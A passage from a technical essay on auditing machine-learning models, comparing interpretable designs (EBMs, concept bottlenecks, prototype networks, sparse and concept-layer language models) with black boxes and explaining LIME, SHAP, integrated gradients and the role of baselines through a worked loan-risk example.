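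So Rudin's claim was close to correct for the black boxes of 2018, at least in classification. It looks weaker against Kumo-Tabular, one of a newer class of pretrained tabular models. An EBM would be expected to beat it on only one or two data sets in a hundred. These newer models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, and developers pretrain them on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. To make a prediction, the model takes the bank's entire table of past loans and the new applicant's data as input and outputs a probability, with no further training on the bank's data.

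This lead may be smaller in practice, because TabArena splits its data at random, while many of a bank's future applicants will differ from its past ones. Cheng and colleagues also report results for BeyondArena, a collection of 142 data sets where some tests use data from later dates or from groups absent from training. Kumo-Tabular leads the strongest version of LightGBM, which averages several configurations, by about 550 points in TabArena and about 280 in BeyondArena, so its expected share of wins falls from 96% to 83%. The two collections also differ in other ways, and Cheng and colleagues give no BeyondArena score for an EBM.

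An auditor can use a pretrained model as a benchmark even if the bank does not intend to deploy one. This takes little work because these models perform well without tuning. If the pretrained model does no better than the EBM on the bank's own data, there is probably little accuracy left to gain, and the bank's case for a black box is weak. If it does much better, the auditor knows that the EBM is missing something and can start looking for it.

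### Readable versions of pretrained models

Researchers have started to build pretrained models whose last step people can read. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, describe one called KernelICL. It starts from an existing model, TabICL, and replaces the final layers with a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data:

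prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Here yᵢ is 1 if past borrower i defaulted and 0 otherwise, and the weights add up to 1. A borrower gets a larger weight if the network represents them as more similar to the new applicant. On 55 data sets, the main version was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 83.1% for a single TabICL model and 83.3% for a group of them. Miftachov and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but with 14 methods included, the test could easily have missed a small real difference.

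A loan officer could look up the borrowers with the largest weights and check whether they resemble the applicant, but the model spreads its weights over too many borrowers to review. Miftachov and colleagues measure this spread by perplexity, the number of equally weighted cases that would be as spread out as the actual weights. In the main version of the model, perplexity averages 29% of the training data, so a decision based on 10,000 past loans would draw on the equivalent of about 2,900. When the researchers restricted the model to the five nearest cases, accuracy fell to 81.3%, which shows the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy within a single model.

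The weights also don't explain why the network treats two people as similar. Miftachov and colleagues found that, in a diabetes data set, the five nearest cases matched the patient especially closely on blood glucose and body mass index, which doctors already regard as major risk factors. That is encouraging, but it is one data set, and an auditor would want to run the same check for postcode or ethnicity on the bank's own data.

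TICL³, which Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, introduced in October, gives weights to features instead of past cases. It works in four steps:

1. A pretrained model, TabICLv2, makes a prediction for every row of the training data, without seeing that row's label.
2. The program fits one linear model, shared by all cases, to those predictions.
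3. For each new applicant, it finds the 400 most similar past cases according to the network, and fits a second linear model to whatever the shared one got wrong on them.
4. It adds the two sets of weights together and uses the result to score the applicant.

Eisenberg and colleagues tested TICL³ in 386 evaluations across four collections of classification data. On average, it was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2. It beat CatBoost, another strong program based on boosted trees, in 266 of the evaluations. It was also more accurate on average than an EBM in all four collections, by 0.8 to 3.8 points. However, the researchers limited every training table to 1,600 rows, and Erickson and colleagues found that pretrained models have their greatest advantage on small datasets. The comparison may therefore make TICL³ look better than it would on larger tables, and it is weak evidence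 of how TICL³ would perform for a bank with a million past loans.

The models ranked in the same order for regression. On 119 data sets, the average error as a fraction of the spread of the outcomes was 0.48 for TabICLv2, 0.52 for TICL³, 0.54 for CatBoost and 0.60 for the EBM.

These models close much of the gap, but they are readable in a weaker sense than an EBM. An auditor can examine an EBM's single set of curves once and know how the model treats everybody, whereas TICL³ has a different formula for each applicant. Only its shared linear model applies to everyone, and on ten data sets that model alone was right 76% of the time, compared with 90% after the local corrections. TICL³ is therefore competitive mostly because of corrections that change from case to case. The formula can also shift abruptly when a small change in an applicant's details brings in different neighbours.

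XNNTab, a model by Elhadri and colleagues, uses one formula for everybody but is hard to read because each decision can involve many features. It trains an ordinary neural network, then uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first one's internal numbers as a smaller set of active features. A separate program describes each feature by a rule, such as being unmarried, under 35 and without much schooling, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. XNNTab was about as accurate as the ordinary network, and usually level with XGBoost or slightly behind it. But an average decision involved 29 active features on census data about income and 115 on a task of classifying forest cover. The rules are also post hoc and incomplete, and one covered only 24% of the people who strongly activated its feature.

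TICL³'s weights describe the final sum exactly, but they don't show an auditor looking for discrimination how each feature affected the choice of neighbours or the fitting of the weights. Eisenberg and colleagues warn that a feature with zero weight can still influence the prediction. Even if postcode has zero weight in every applicant's formula, the network may still use it to decide which past borrowers each applicant resembles. To find out, the auditor would have to change the postcode, rerun the whole system and see whether the score moves, as with any other black box.

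## The accuracy given up on images and text

An additive model of a photograph would need one curve for the brightness of each pixel. The curves would be easy to read but useless, because a pixel that shows a bird's beak in one photo can show sky in the next. A word means more on its own than a pixel does, though a nearby "not" can reverse its meaning. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, point out that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, unlike swapping two pixels or two words.

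An explainable boosting machine's good results on tables don't carry over to images and text. The raw input first has to be turned into units that a person could name, such as a curved beak or a complaint about a battery, and in practice a neural network has done this. The calculation from those units to a prediction can be as simple as a scorecard. An auditor has to measure how much accuracy this design loses and also check that the units mean what their names suggest, because some of the smallest published losses come from models whose units don't.

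### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen, then uses only those concepts to predict the label. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build one from an ordinary network:

1. People label each training image with concepts as well as the answer. For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is a grade of arthritis.
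2. The developer resizes one layer of the network so that it has one neuron per concept.
3. Training adjusts everything up to that layer, a function g, until each neuron matches its concept.
4. A smaller model, f, learns to predict the answer from the concepts. The prediction for an image x is f(g(x)).

New images need no concept labels. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a blemish for a bone spur, she can correct the bone spur value and get a new grade.

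Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts: separately, one after the other, and jointly. Joint training minimises the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, so a small λ allows larger concept errors if they improve the answers. The tests used 36,369 knee X-ray cases with ten concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour. The knee figures are typical errors (root mean square) on a four-level scale.

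| Model | Bird species wrong | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Bottleneck, one part after the other | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, trained jointly | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

The bottleneck model lost no accuracy on knees. On birds it lost 2.4 percentage points with joint training and over six otherwise, compared with an ordinary network that never saw the concept labels. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison because it learned the concepts as a side task, without having to predict through them. Against that network, the jointly trained bottleneck lost 3.7 points on birds. The knee model probably did better because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so little other information was needed. The 112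 bird attributes leave out much of what distinguishes the 200 species.

Labelling thousands of images with concepts is expensive, so many newer methods use a language model to generate a list of concepts and a model trained on images and captions to score them. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared such a bottleneck with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to an image network's internal numbers. On 100 object categories, the bottleneck scored 85.5% and the probe 91.3%; on 365 kinds of scene, they scored 35.4% and 47.3%. With the strongest image network they tried, the gap on objects fell to 0.4 points. *AnyBottle* (2026), which selects a small set of concepts without human labels, reports matching or beating a black box on four of six image data sets and coming within two points on the other two. If the scores really measure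 the concepts they are named after, the loss in accuracy is now small for many image tasks.

### Concept scores that carry more than their names

Concept scores often leak, meaning that they carry information about the label that the concept itself doesn't contain. Suppose two species both have black wings, and the network gives the first a score of 0.99 for "black wings" and the second 0.91. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, but f, which predicts the species from the scores, can use the difference to tell the two apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to such soft scores, and notes that researchers have found it both in joint training and when the concepts are trained first.

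When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with Roman law terms, and then with random strings such as "yeoxs", a common type of bottleneck still reached over 85% accuracy on the 100 object categories. This is possible because both steps are linear. If z is the list of numbers from the image network, the concept scores are Az and the class scores are B(Az), where A and B are tables of weights. BA is also a table of weights, so with enough concepts the second step can undo the first and classify the image directly from z. When the researchers put a nonlinear step before the concepts, meaningless concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points, as they should.

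Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so an ordinary performance test won't reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) suggests training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's concept scores. If the scores predict the answer better than the true labels do, they must contain information beyond the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so any accuracy above chance comes from leakage. An auditor would need the training data to run either test.

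*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined the bird photographs that most of this research uses. Koh and colleagues had given every photo of a species the same concept labels, by majority vote, so a photo that shows only a bird's head has labels for its legs. These shared labels match what annotators saw in each photo only about 82% of the time. A network can match every concept label by identifying the species and outputting that species' labels.

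Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well a classifier could identify the species from the annotators' true labels for each photo. The best one got 37.5%. Reported accuracies for concept models are commonly over 70%, though 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, since only one person labelled each photo and made mistakes. One popular design, the concept embedding model, stores a list of numbers for each concept as well as a score. Trained on the labels for individual photos, it identified 67.5% of birds. A classifier given only its concept scores got 52.2%, and one given the scores rounded to yes or no got 38.8%, close to the result from the true labels. But an ordinary concept bottleneck model still got 52.1% after rounding, presumably because a pattern of 112 right or wrong answers can itself identify a species.

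Most of the extra information came from letting each concept use the whole photo. When the researchers restricted each concept to small patches, the accuracy achievable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, a model trained on the shared labels tended to use the head, which is very distinctive, to classify wings and tails. Blurring the relevant body part changed the concept embedding model's predicted species in 19% of cases but lowered the concept score by only 0.03 on average, so a person checking the scores would not have known why the prediction changed.

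*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage need not make a model less interpretable. Saralajew and colleagues partly agree, since a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some extra information to be accurate. This is a reasonable case for leakage on grounds of accuracy, but an audit that relies on the list would miss the extra information, which could be a patient's sex or ethnicity. A company that wants to call such a model interpretable should report its accuracy with the leakage removed, which could be about 30 points lower on the bird data.

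### Comparing parts of an image with training examples

Prototype networks avoid the need for names by pointing to examples. In *This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced a model called ProtoPNet, the network identifies a bird in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photo into a grid of vectors, one for each region.
2. The model compares every region with its prototypes, each of which matches a patch of some training photo. There are ten per species, so 2,000 for 200 species.
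3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the best-matching region.
4. It multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to give each species a score.

The explanation is then a set of pairs, such as the wing of the bird being identified and a similar wing from the training data. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) compares ProtoPNet and an improved version, ProtoPNeXt, with the plain networks they build on. The table gives the percentage of birds each model identified correctly.

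| Underlying network | Plain | ProtoPNet | ProtoPNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 74.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 74.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 86.4 |
| VGG-16 | 78.2 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| VGG-19 | 80.0 | 75.4 | 80.7 |

ProtoPNet lost up to 4.6 points of accuracy, but ProtoPNeXt beat the plain network in four cases out of six, so the loss is not consistent. However, some older results are probably too high. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) found that ProtoPNet's original code let accuracy on the test photos influence training. Choosing the ProtoPNeXt version that did best on the test photos, instead of on separate validation photos, raised its measured accuracy by up to 2.1 points.

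The pairs of patches can also be misleading. According to *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), a poor prototype network may match the head of one bird with the stomach of another. Networks whose prototypes consistently matched the same body part were also generally more accurate, which is some evidence against a trade-off within this family. But a deep network's vector for one region can draw on most of the photo, so the patch shown may not be what produced the match. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* uses a shallower network to limit this, and still reports better accuracy than ProtoPNet. A pair of patches also doesn't show whether the match depends on colour or shape, so the readable model needs a post hoc method, such as the one in *This Looks Like That, Because ...* (2020), to explain each prototype.

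### Star ratings from review text

Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, measured the loss in accuracy on a small text task, predicting an Amazon review's star rating from its words. They used 10,000 reviews from each of four product categories, with the five ratings equally common, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

A fixed list of positive and negative words, with some rules for combining them, reached 25% to 32% accuracy. Logistic regression on weighted word counts, which gives each word a readable weight for each rating, reached 48% to 54%. BERT, a neural language model from 2018, reached 54% to 56%. Logistic regression was 2.0 to 5.8 points less accurate than BERT, depending on the category. Replacing it with a neural network on the same word counts made little difference, with results between 1.8 points worse and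 1.4 points better. The improvement came from a better representation of the text. BERT also had an unfair advantage, because its developers had already trained it on product reviews.

Atrey and colleagues then gave BERT's predicted rating to the logistic regression as an extra input. This combination beat BERT alone in two categories and came close in the others. However, its most useful input is the output of a black box, so a reader can see how much weight BERT's rating gets but not how BERT produced it.

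The study also scores each model's interpretability, using ratings from 20 experts and the number of parameters, and concludes that accuracy generally improves as interpretability falls. But the scoring system adds up the scores of a model's components, so it implausibly ranks a simple probability model with a table of word vectors as less interpretable than BERT.

### Language models made mostly of zeros

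Predicting a review's star rating requires only a rough idea of what the review says. But a language model has to predict the next word of almost any text, which requires more concepts than anyone could list. One response is to make the network itself simple enough to trace.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained, so each neuron had few connections to trace. Fitting a sparse autoencoder to a finished model, by contrast, leaves the model's weights unchanged.

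To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a quotation with a single or double quote mark. For each task, they found the smallest circuit that still did the task well, fixing every other part of the network at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects a quote mark, another records which kind it is, and a later part of the network copies that record to the end of the text.

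Another circuit keeps track of how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and when they tested very long lists, the model closed them wrongly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Reading the circuit led to a fault that a standard test could easily have missed, which is what an auditor would want from a readable model. Still, the researchers chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work.

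The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of comparable ability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary language model's loss is roughly proportional to compute^−0.06. If the same law applies, a sparse model's loss at equal compute would be about 1.3 times (100^0.06) to 1.5 times (1,000^0.06) that of an ordinary model. This estimate is rough, since Madsen and colleagues trained on web text, but the penalty is large. They needed a thousand times the compute to reduce loss by a factor of about 1.5.

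In sparse models, removing more weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and predictions better, but Gao and colleagues could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A follow-up from July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. It tested existing small models, so it strengthens the case that they are readable but does not make them more capable.

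### Language models with a concept layer

The largest language model that its developers describe as interpretable by design is probably Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs described in August 2026. It has 8 billion parameters, and it generates text by filling in masked words. Madsen and colleagues put a concept layer between the main network and the final step that chooses a word. The layer splits the network's internal vector into three parts, so the score for a candidate word y is an exact sum:

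score(y) = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The named concepts come from a library of over 33,000 that the company built by labelling its training text. The model learned about three times as many unnamed ones. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each word. A user can strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer accounts for 88% of the total size of these contributions, but this includes the unnamed concepts, which nobody has described. They considered dropping the remainder, which would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but kept it because the model lost too much ability without it. The main network below the layer is still a black box, and they do not claim to explain it.

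To find out whether the layer hurts larger models more, the team trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. They conclude that the layer imposes a small, fixed offset. Loss fell slightly faster with the layer, in proportion to compute^−0.07, but they suspect that this is partly an artefact, because the concept library made up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and worsened their performance. The trend is encouraging, but the experiment does not show how much worse Steerling-8B is than an ordinary model with the same data and compute.

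The comparison with other companies' models doesn't settle that either. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B and 60.0% for LLaMA3 8B, and the other models had all used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Madsen and colleagues call this competitive, which seems fair, but the claim is harder to accept after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. The tuned model averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, against 55.4% for LLaMA3 8B. Steerling-8B went from 10% below the average of the same five other models to 26% below, although the benchmarks were not all the same.

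Leakage is a problem here too. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also encodes gender. The arithmetic would still be exact, but an auditor who found no contribution from a gender concept would wrongly conclude that gender played no part. The paper's measure of overlap between the named and unnamed concepts nearly doubled during instruction tuning, from 1.5 to 2.9, so the named concepts may give a less complete account of the tuned model, which is the one people would use.

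Other concept-layer language models are far smaller. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several designs, including a miniature Steerling, at 5 to 10 million parameters.

All these models are far behind the strongest models of late 2026, which can prove open mathematical conjectures and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. Before instruction tuning, Steerling-8B solved 44% of a set of school arithmetic problems and 8% of a harder mathematics set. Its training took about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Gao and colleagues hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, but think the method is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model. An auditor can reasonably ask a hospital to try a concept bottleneck for its X-rays, but no interpretable substitute yet exists for a leading language model, so its auditor has to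 work with the black box.

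## Explaining a black box from its inputs and outputs

An auditor can experiment on a black box by changing an input, running the system again and recording how the output changes. Most post hoc methods work this way, but a few also need gradients or the training data, which only the owner can supply. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* traces many errors to people using a method that measures something other than what they want to know.

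A formula small enough to check by hand makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a bank's model estimates the percentage risk that an applicant will default as

f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab

where a is 1 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year and b is 1 if they have high debts. The estimate is 10% for someone with neither problem, 14% for a missed payment alone, 12% for high debts alone and 22% for both. The auditor can't see the formula, but can submit applicants and read off the scores. The case to explain is the applicant with both problems, (1,1), and the baseline for comparison is (0,0).

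### Permutation importance and partial dependence

Permutation importance covers the whole model. It measures how much worse the model predicts after someone shuffles one column of the data, so that each applicant gets another applicant's value for that feature:

importance = average error after shuffling − average error before

Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common and the bank's estimates are correct. Shuffling the missed-payment column changes the entry for about half the applicants. Their scores move by 4 points if they have low debts and by 10 if they have high debts, so the average squared error rises by ½ × (4² + 10²)/2 = 29. Shuffling the debts column instead raises it by 17. Real results vary from one shuffle to the next, so an auditor should shuffle several times and report the spread.

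A feature can have a low score even if the model uses it. *General Pitfalls* describes a boosted-tree model trained to predict random numbers from 20 columns of other random numbers. On new data, permutation importance rated every column as irrelevant because none of them improved the predictions. But SHAP (explained below) showed that the model was using many of them. A lender's model could likewise use postcode in a way that changes people's scores without making them more accurate, and permutation importance on new data could miss this.

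Permutation importance also describes only one model from the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict almost equally well. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, 2018) calculates the range of importance across the whole set and applies this to Florida criminal records to study reliance on race and sex. This could help audit a secret model, because if every accurate model in a broad family relies on a feature, an accurate secret model in that family must rely on it too.

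A partial dependence plot shows how the average output changes with one feature. The auditor sets a = 0 for every applicant and averages the scores, then repeats this with a = 1. If half of the applicants have high debts, the averages are 11% and 18%, a rise of 7 points. The score rises by 4 points for applicants with low debts and 10 for those with high debts, so no applicant's score rises by 7.

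An average curve can hide a feature's large effects on individual cases. In an artificial example in *General Pitfalls*, a feature raises the outcome for half of the cases and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, so the average curve is almost flat. An auditor who saw only that curve could conclude that the feature had no effect, even though it had a large effect on every case. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) suggests drawing a separate curve for each case, which would reveal the two groups.

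### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to a black box's behaviour around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. List the components of the case that could be present or absent, such as the words in a review or patches of a photo.
2. Make thousands of copies, each with some components removed at random. In photos, LIME paints the missing patches grey.
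3. Run the black box on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that gets smaller the more it differs from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, usually with a limit on the number of components, and report its slopes.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original case, z is one of the copies, D is the distance between them and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The user chooses the kernel width σ, which controls how quickly the weights fall with distance.

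The loan applicant has only two components, so there are four possible copies. The table shows the linear fit under three sets of weights.

| Weights on (1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0) | Slope for a | Slope for b | Fitted risk for (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 5 | 20.5% |
| 1, ½, ½, ¼ | 8 | 6 | 21.3% |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 10 | 8 | 22% |

A linear model has no term for the 6 extra points that come from having both problems, so it can't match all four scores, and the weight on each case determines where the errors fall. With equal weights, it is off by 1.5 points on every score, including the applicant's. Leaving out the case farthest from hers, (0,0), lets it match the other three exactly, but it then predicts a 4% risk for someone with neither problem, while the black box gives 10%.

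Each of the three is a correct fit to a different neighbourhood. The slopes of 10 and 8 are what the applicant would gain by removing one of her two problems. The slopes of 7 and 5 average this gain with the effect on people who don't have the other problem. A report that gives only "missed payment: 7" therefore omits the neighbourhood, which the reader needs to interpret the number.

Even the sign of a slope can depend on the neighbourhood. If the formula contained −5b instead of 2b, equal weights would give debts a slope of −2, and dropping the far point would give +1. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that changing the kernel width can reverse signs, and recommends large widths because very small widths shrink the slopes to zero. But a large enough width gives every copy nearly the same weight, so the explanation is no longer very local.

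Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, saw similar problems when they explained a random forest trained on wine data. Three widths gave very different explanations of the same wine, and at the smallest width every slope was zero. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) points out that there is no standard rule for choosing the width in a real case. An auditor should try several widths and several random samples, and report only the findings that hold across them.

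Ribeiro and colleagues also recommend reporting how well the simple model fits, which would warn the reader about a case like this one. But a poor choice of components can make the method fail completely. If a network classifies photos as "retro" because of their sepia tint, hiding one patch at a time won't reveal the reason, since the tint is in every patch.

One way to describe a whole model is to pick a small set of cases whose explanations cover as many important features as possible. This is better than reading explanations at random, but it could easily leave out a rule that affects only a small group, because a feature counts as more important if it appears in many explanations.

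### SHAP

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the model's output and a baseline. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages over every possible order. The result is each feature's Shapley value:

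φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i. The output with only the features in S present is v(S). The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the loan applicant there are two orders:

| Order | Contribution of a | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|
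| a, then b | 14 − 10 = 4 | 22 − 14 = 8 |
| b, then a | 22 − 12 = 10 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 7 | 5 |

The values add up to 12, which is 22 − 10. LIME with equal weights gave the same slopes but estimated the applicant's risk at 20.5%, so its parts did not add up to her actual score. With more features, the slopes can differ as well.

Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so calculating exact Shapley values is often impractical. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates them from a sample of subsets by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, but with weights that make the fit match the output exactly at both the case and the baseline. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least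 as much in every combination.

This proof makes SHAP look more objective than it is, because someone still has to choose both v(S) and the conditions. SHAP also gives only one number per feature, so it has to divide the 6 points from having both problems, and it assigns 3 to each. This convention is reasonable but easy to misread. Someone who sees "missed payment: 7" may tell the applicant that her risk would have been 15% without the missed payment, when it would have been 12%.

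### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

A photo has too many pixels to test every combination. The owner of a neural network can instead calculate a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to draw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photo that matter most to the score for a class such as "dog".

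If a and b could take values between 0 and 1, the gradient for the loan applicant would be 10 for a and 8 for b, the same as LIME's slopes from the three nearest points. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map would show x as irrelevant even though the output depends only on x.

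Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

In the loan example, a and b both equal t along the path from (0,0) to (1,1). The gradient for a is 4 + 6t, which averages 7, and the gradient for b is 2 + 6t, which averages 5. These averages match SHAP's values, but the two methods can differ. If the output is the smaller of two numbers, and the numbers go from (0,0) to (1,3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is smaller along the whole path. SHAP gives half to each because neither number can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

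Usually, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough. The scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), and if they don't, the user needs more calculations.

The method has helped find at least one real fault. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts how molecules behave, and several atoms in one molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. They could not tell why from the scores alone, so they inspected the network and found that its design did not properly combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

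### What the baseline does

Both SHAP and integrated gradients explain how a score differs from a baseline score, so changing the baseline changes the explanation. Against a baseline of (0,0), SHAP attributes 7 points to the missed payment and 5 to the debts. The same woman scores 10 points higher than an applicant with high debts but no missed payment, and with that applicant as the baseline, SHAP attributes all 10 points to the missed payment.

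Many audits would use a set of past applicants as the baseline. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that, in the standard version of SHAP, this is the same as calculating the SHAP values against each past applicant separately and averaging them. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, the missed payment gets 4.25 and the debts get 3.25. These add up to 7.5, the difference between 22 and the average score of 14.5.

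The scores add up correctly in all these cases, so checking the sum won't reveal a badly chosen baseline. A bank could make its treatment of debt look harmless by comparing the applicant only with other people in debt. The auditor should therefore choose the comparison group, or at least ask who is in it.

Using zero as the baseline for every feature is common but often a bad choice. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that it can give strange results because the meaning of zero may be arbitrary. For example, if a data set codes women as 0 and men as 1, an explanation that uses an all-zeros baseline can never attribute any part of a woman's score to her sex. Swapping the codes would make this true of men instead. An average baseline avoids this problem.

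In images, zero usually means black. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for photos of skin cancer because a dark lesion barely differs from it. The distance in the formula is close to zero, so the lesion gets almost no credit, even if the network based its whole diagnosis on it. The researchers used random noise as the baseline instead. This solves the problem for dark lesions, but the scores then depend on a comparison that is harder to interpret.

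*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and proposes a checklist of what studies should report. For an audit, the most useful items are probably the baseline and how the method handles absent features.

### Absent features and unrealistic inputs

Most models can't accept an applicant with no value for income, so a method that removes a feature has to fill in another value. SHAP software usually takes values from other people in the data, and shuffling a column does much the same. When features are correlated, this creates people who could not exist. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Text has the same problem, since deleting random words leaves broken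 sentences (*LIME-LLM*, 2026).

A model's output for such inputs can be almost arbitrary, because the training data contained none like them. Suppose that everyone in the bank's data had either both a missed payment and high debts, with a risk of 22%, or neither, with a risk of 10%. SHAP's 7 points for the missed payment and 5 for the debts then depend on the model's scores for two kinds of applicant that the bank has never seen, 14% for those with only a missed payment and 12% for those with only high debts. Another model could fit the data equally well but give those applicants 20% and 11%. SHAP would then give 10.5 points to the missed payment and 1.5 to the debts, although both models treat every applicant in the data identically.

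One solution is to make smaller changes. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) replaces partial dependence with accumulated local effects. To draw the curve for income, the auditor divides incomes into narrow bands. For the real applicants in each band, the auditor moves income from the bottom of the band to the top and averages the change in score. The auditor then adds up these averages from band to band. Each income stays close to its true value, so the artificial applicants stay realistic.

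Borgonovo and colleagues make shuffling more realistic in a similar way. One of their methods predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the part the prediction misses, after rescaling the data so that no value falls outside the real range. The resulting score measures only the information a feature adds to the rest. Two nearly identical features can therefore both score near zero even when the model relies heavily on them.

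SHAP can also fill in absent features with values that are realistic for the person. Lundberg and Lee defined it this way but approximated it by drawing the absent values independently, because the realistic version is hard to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that drawing them independently is the right definition. They consider a model that outputs x₁, in data where x₁ and x₂ are both 0 half of the time and both 1 the other half. For the case (1,1), the output is ½ above average. Independent filling attributes the whole ½ to x₁, whereas realistic filling attributes ¼ to each feature, even though the model ignores x₂.

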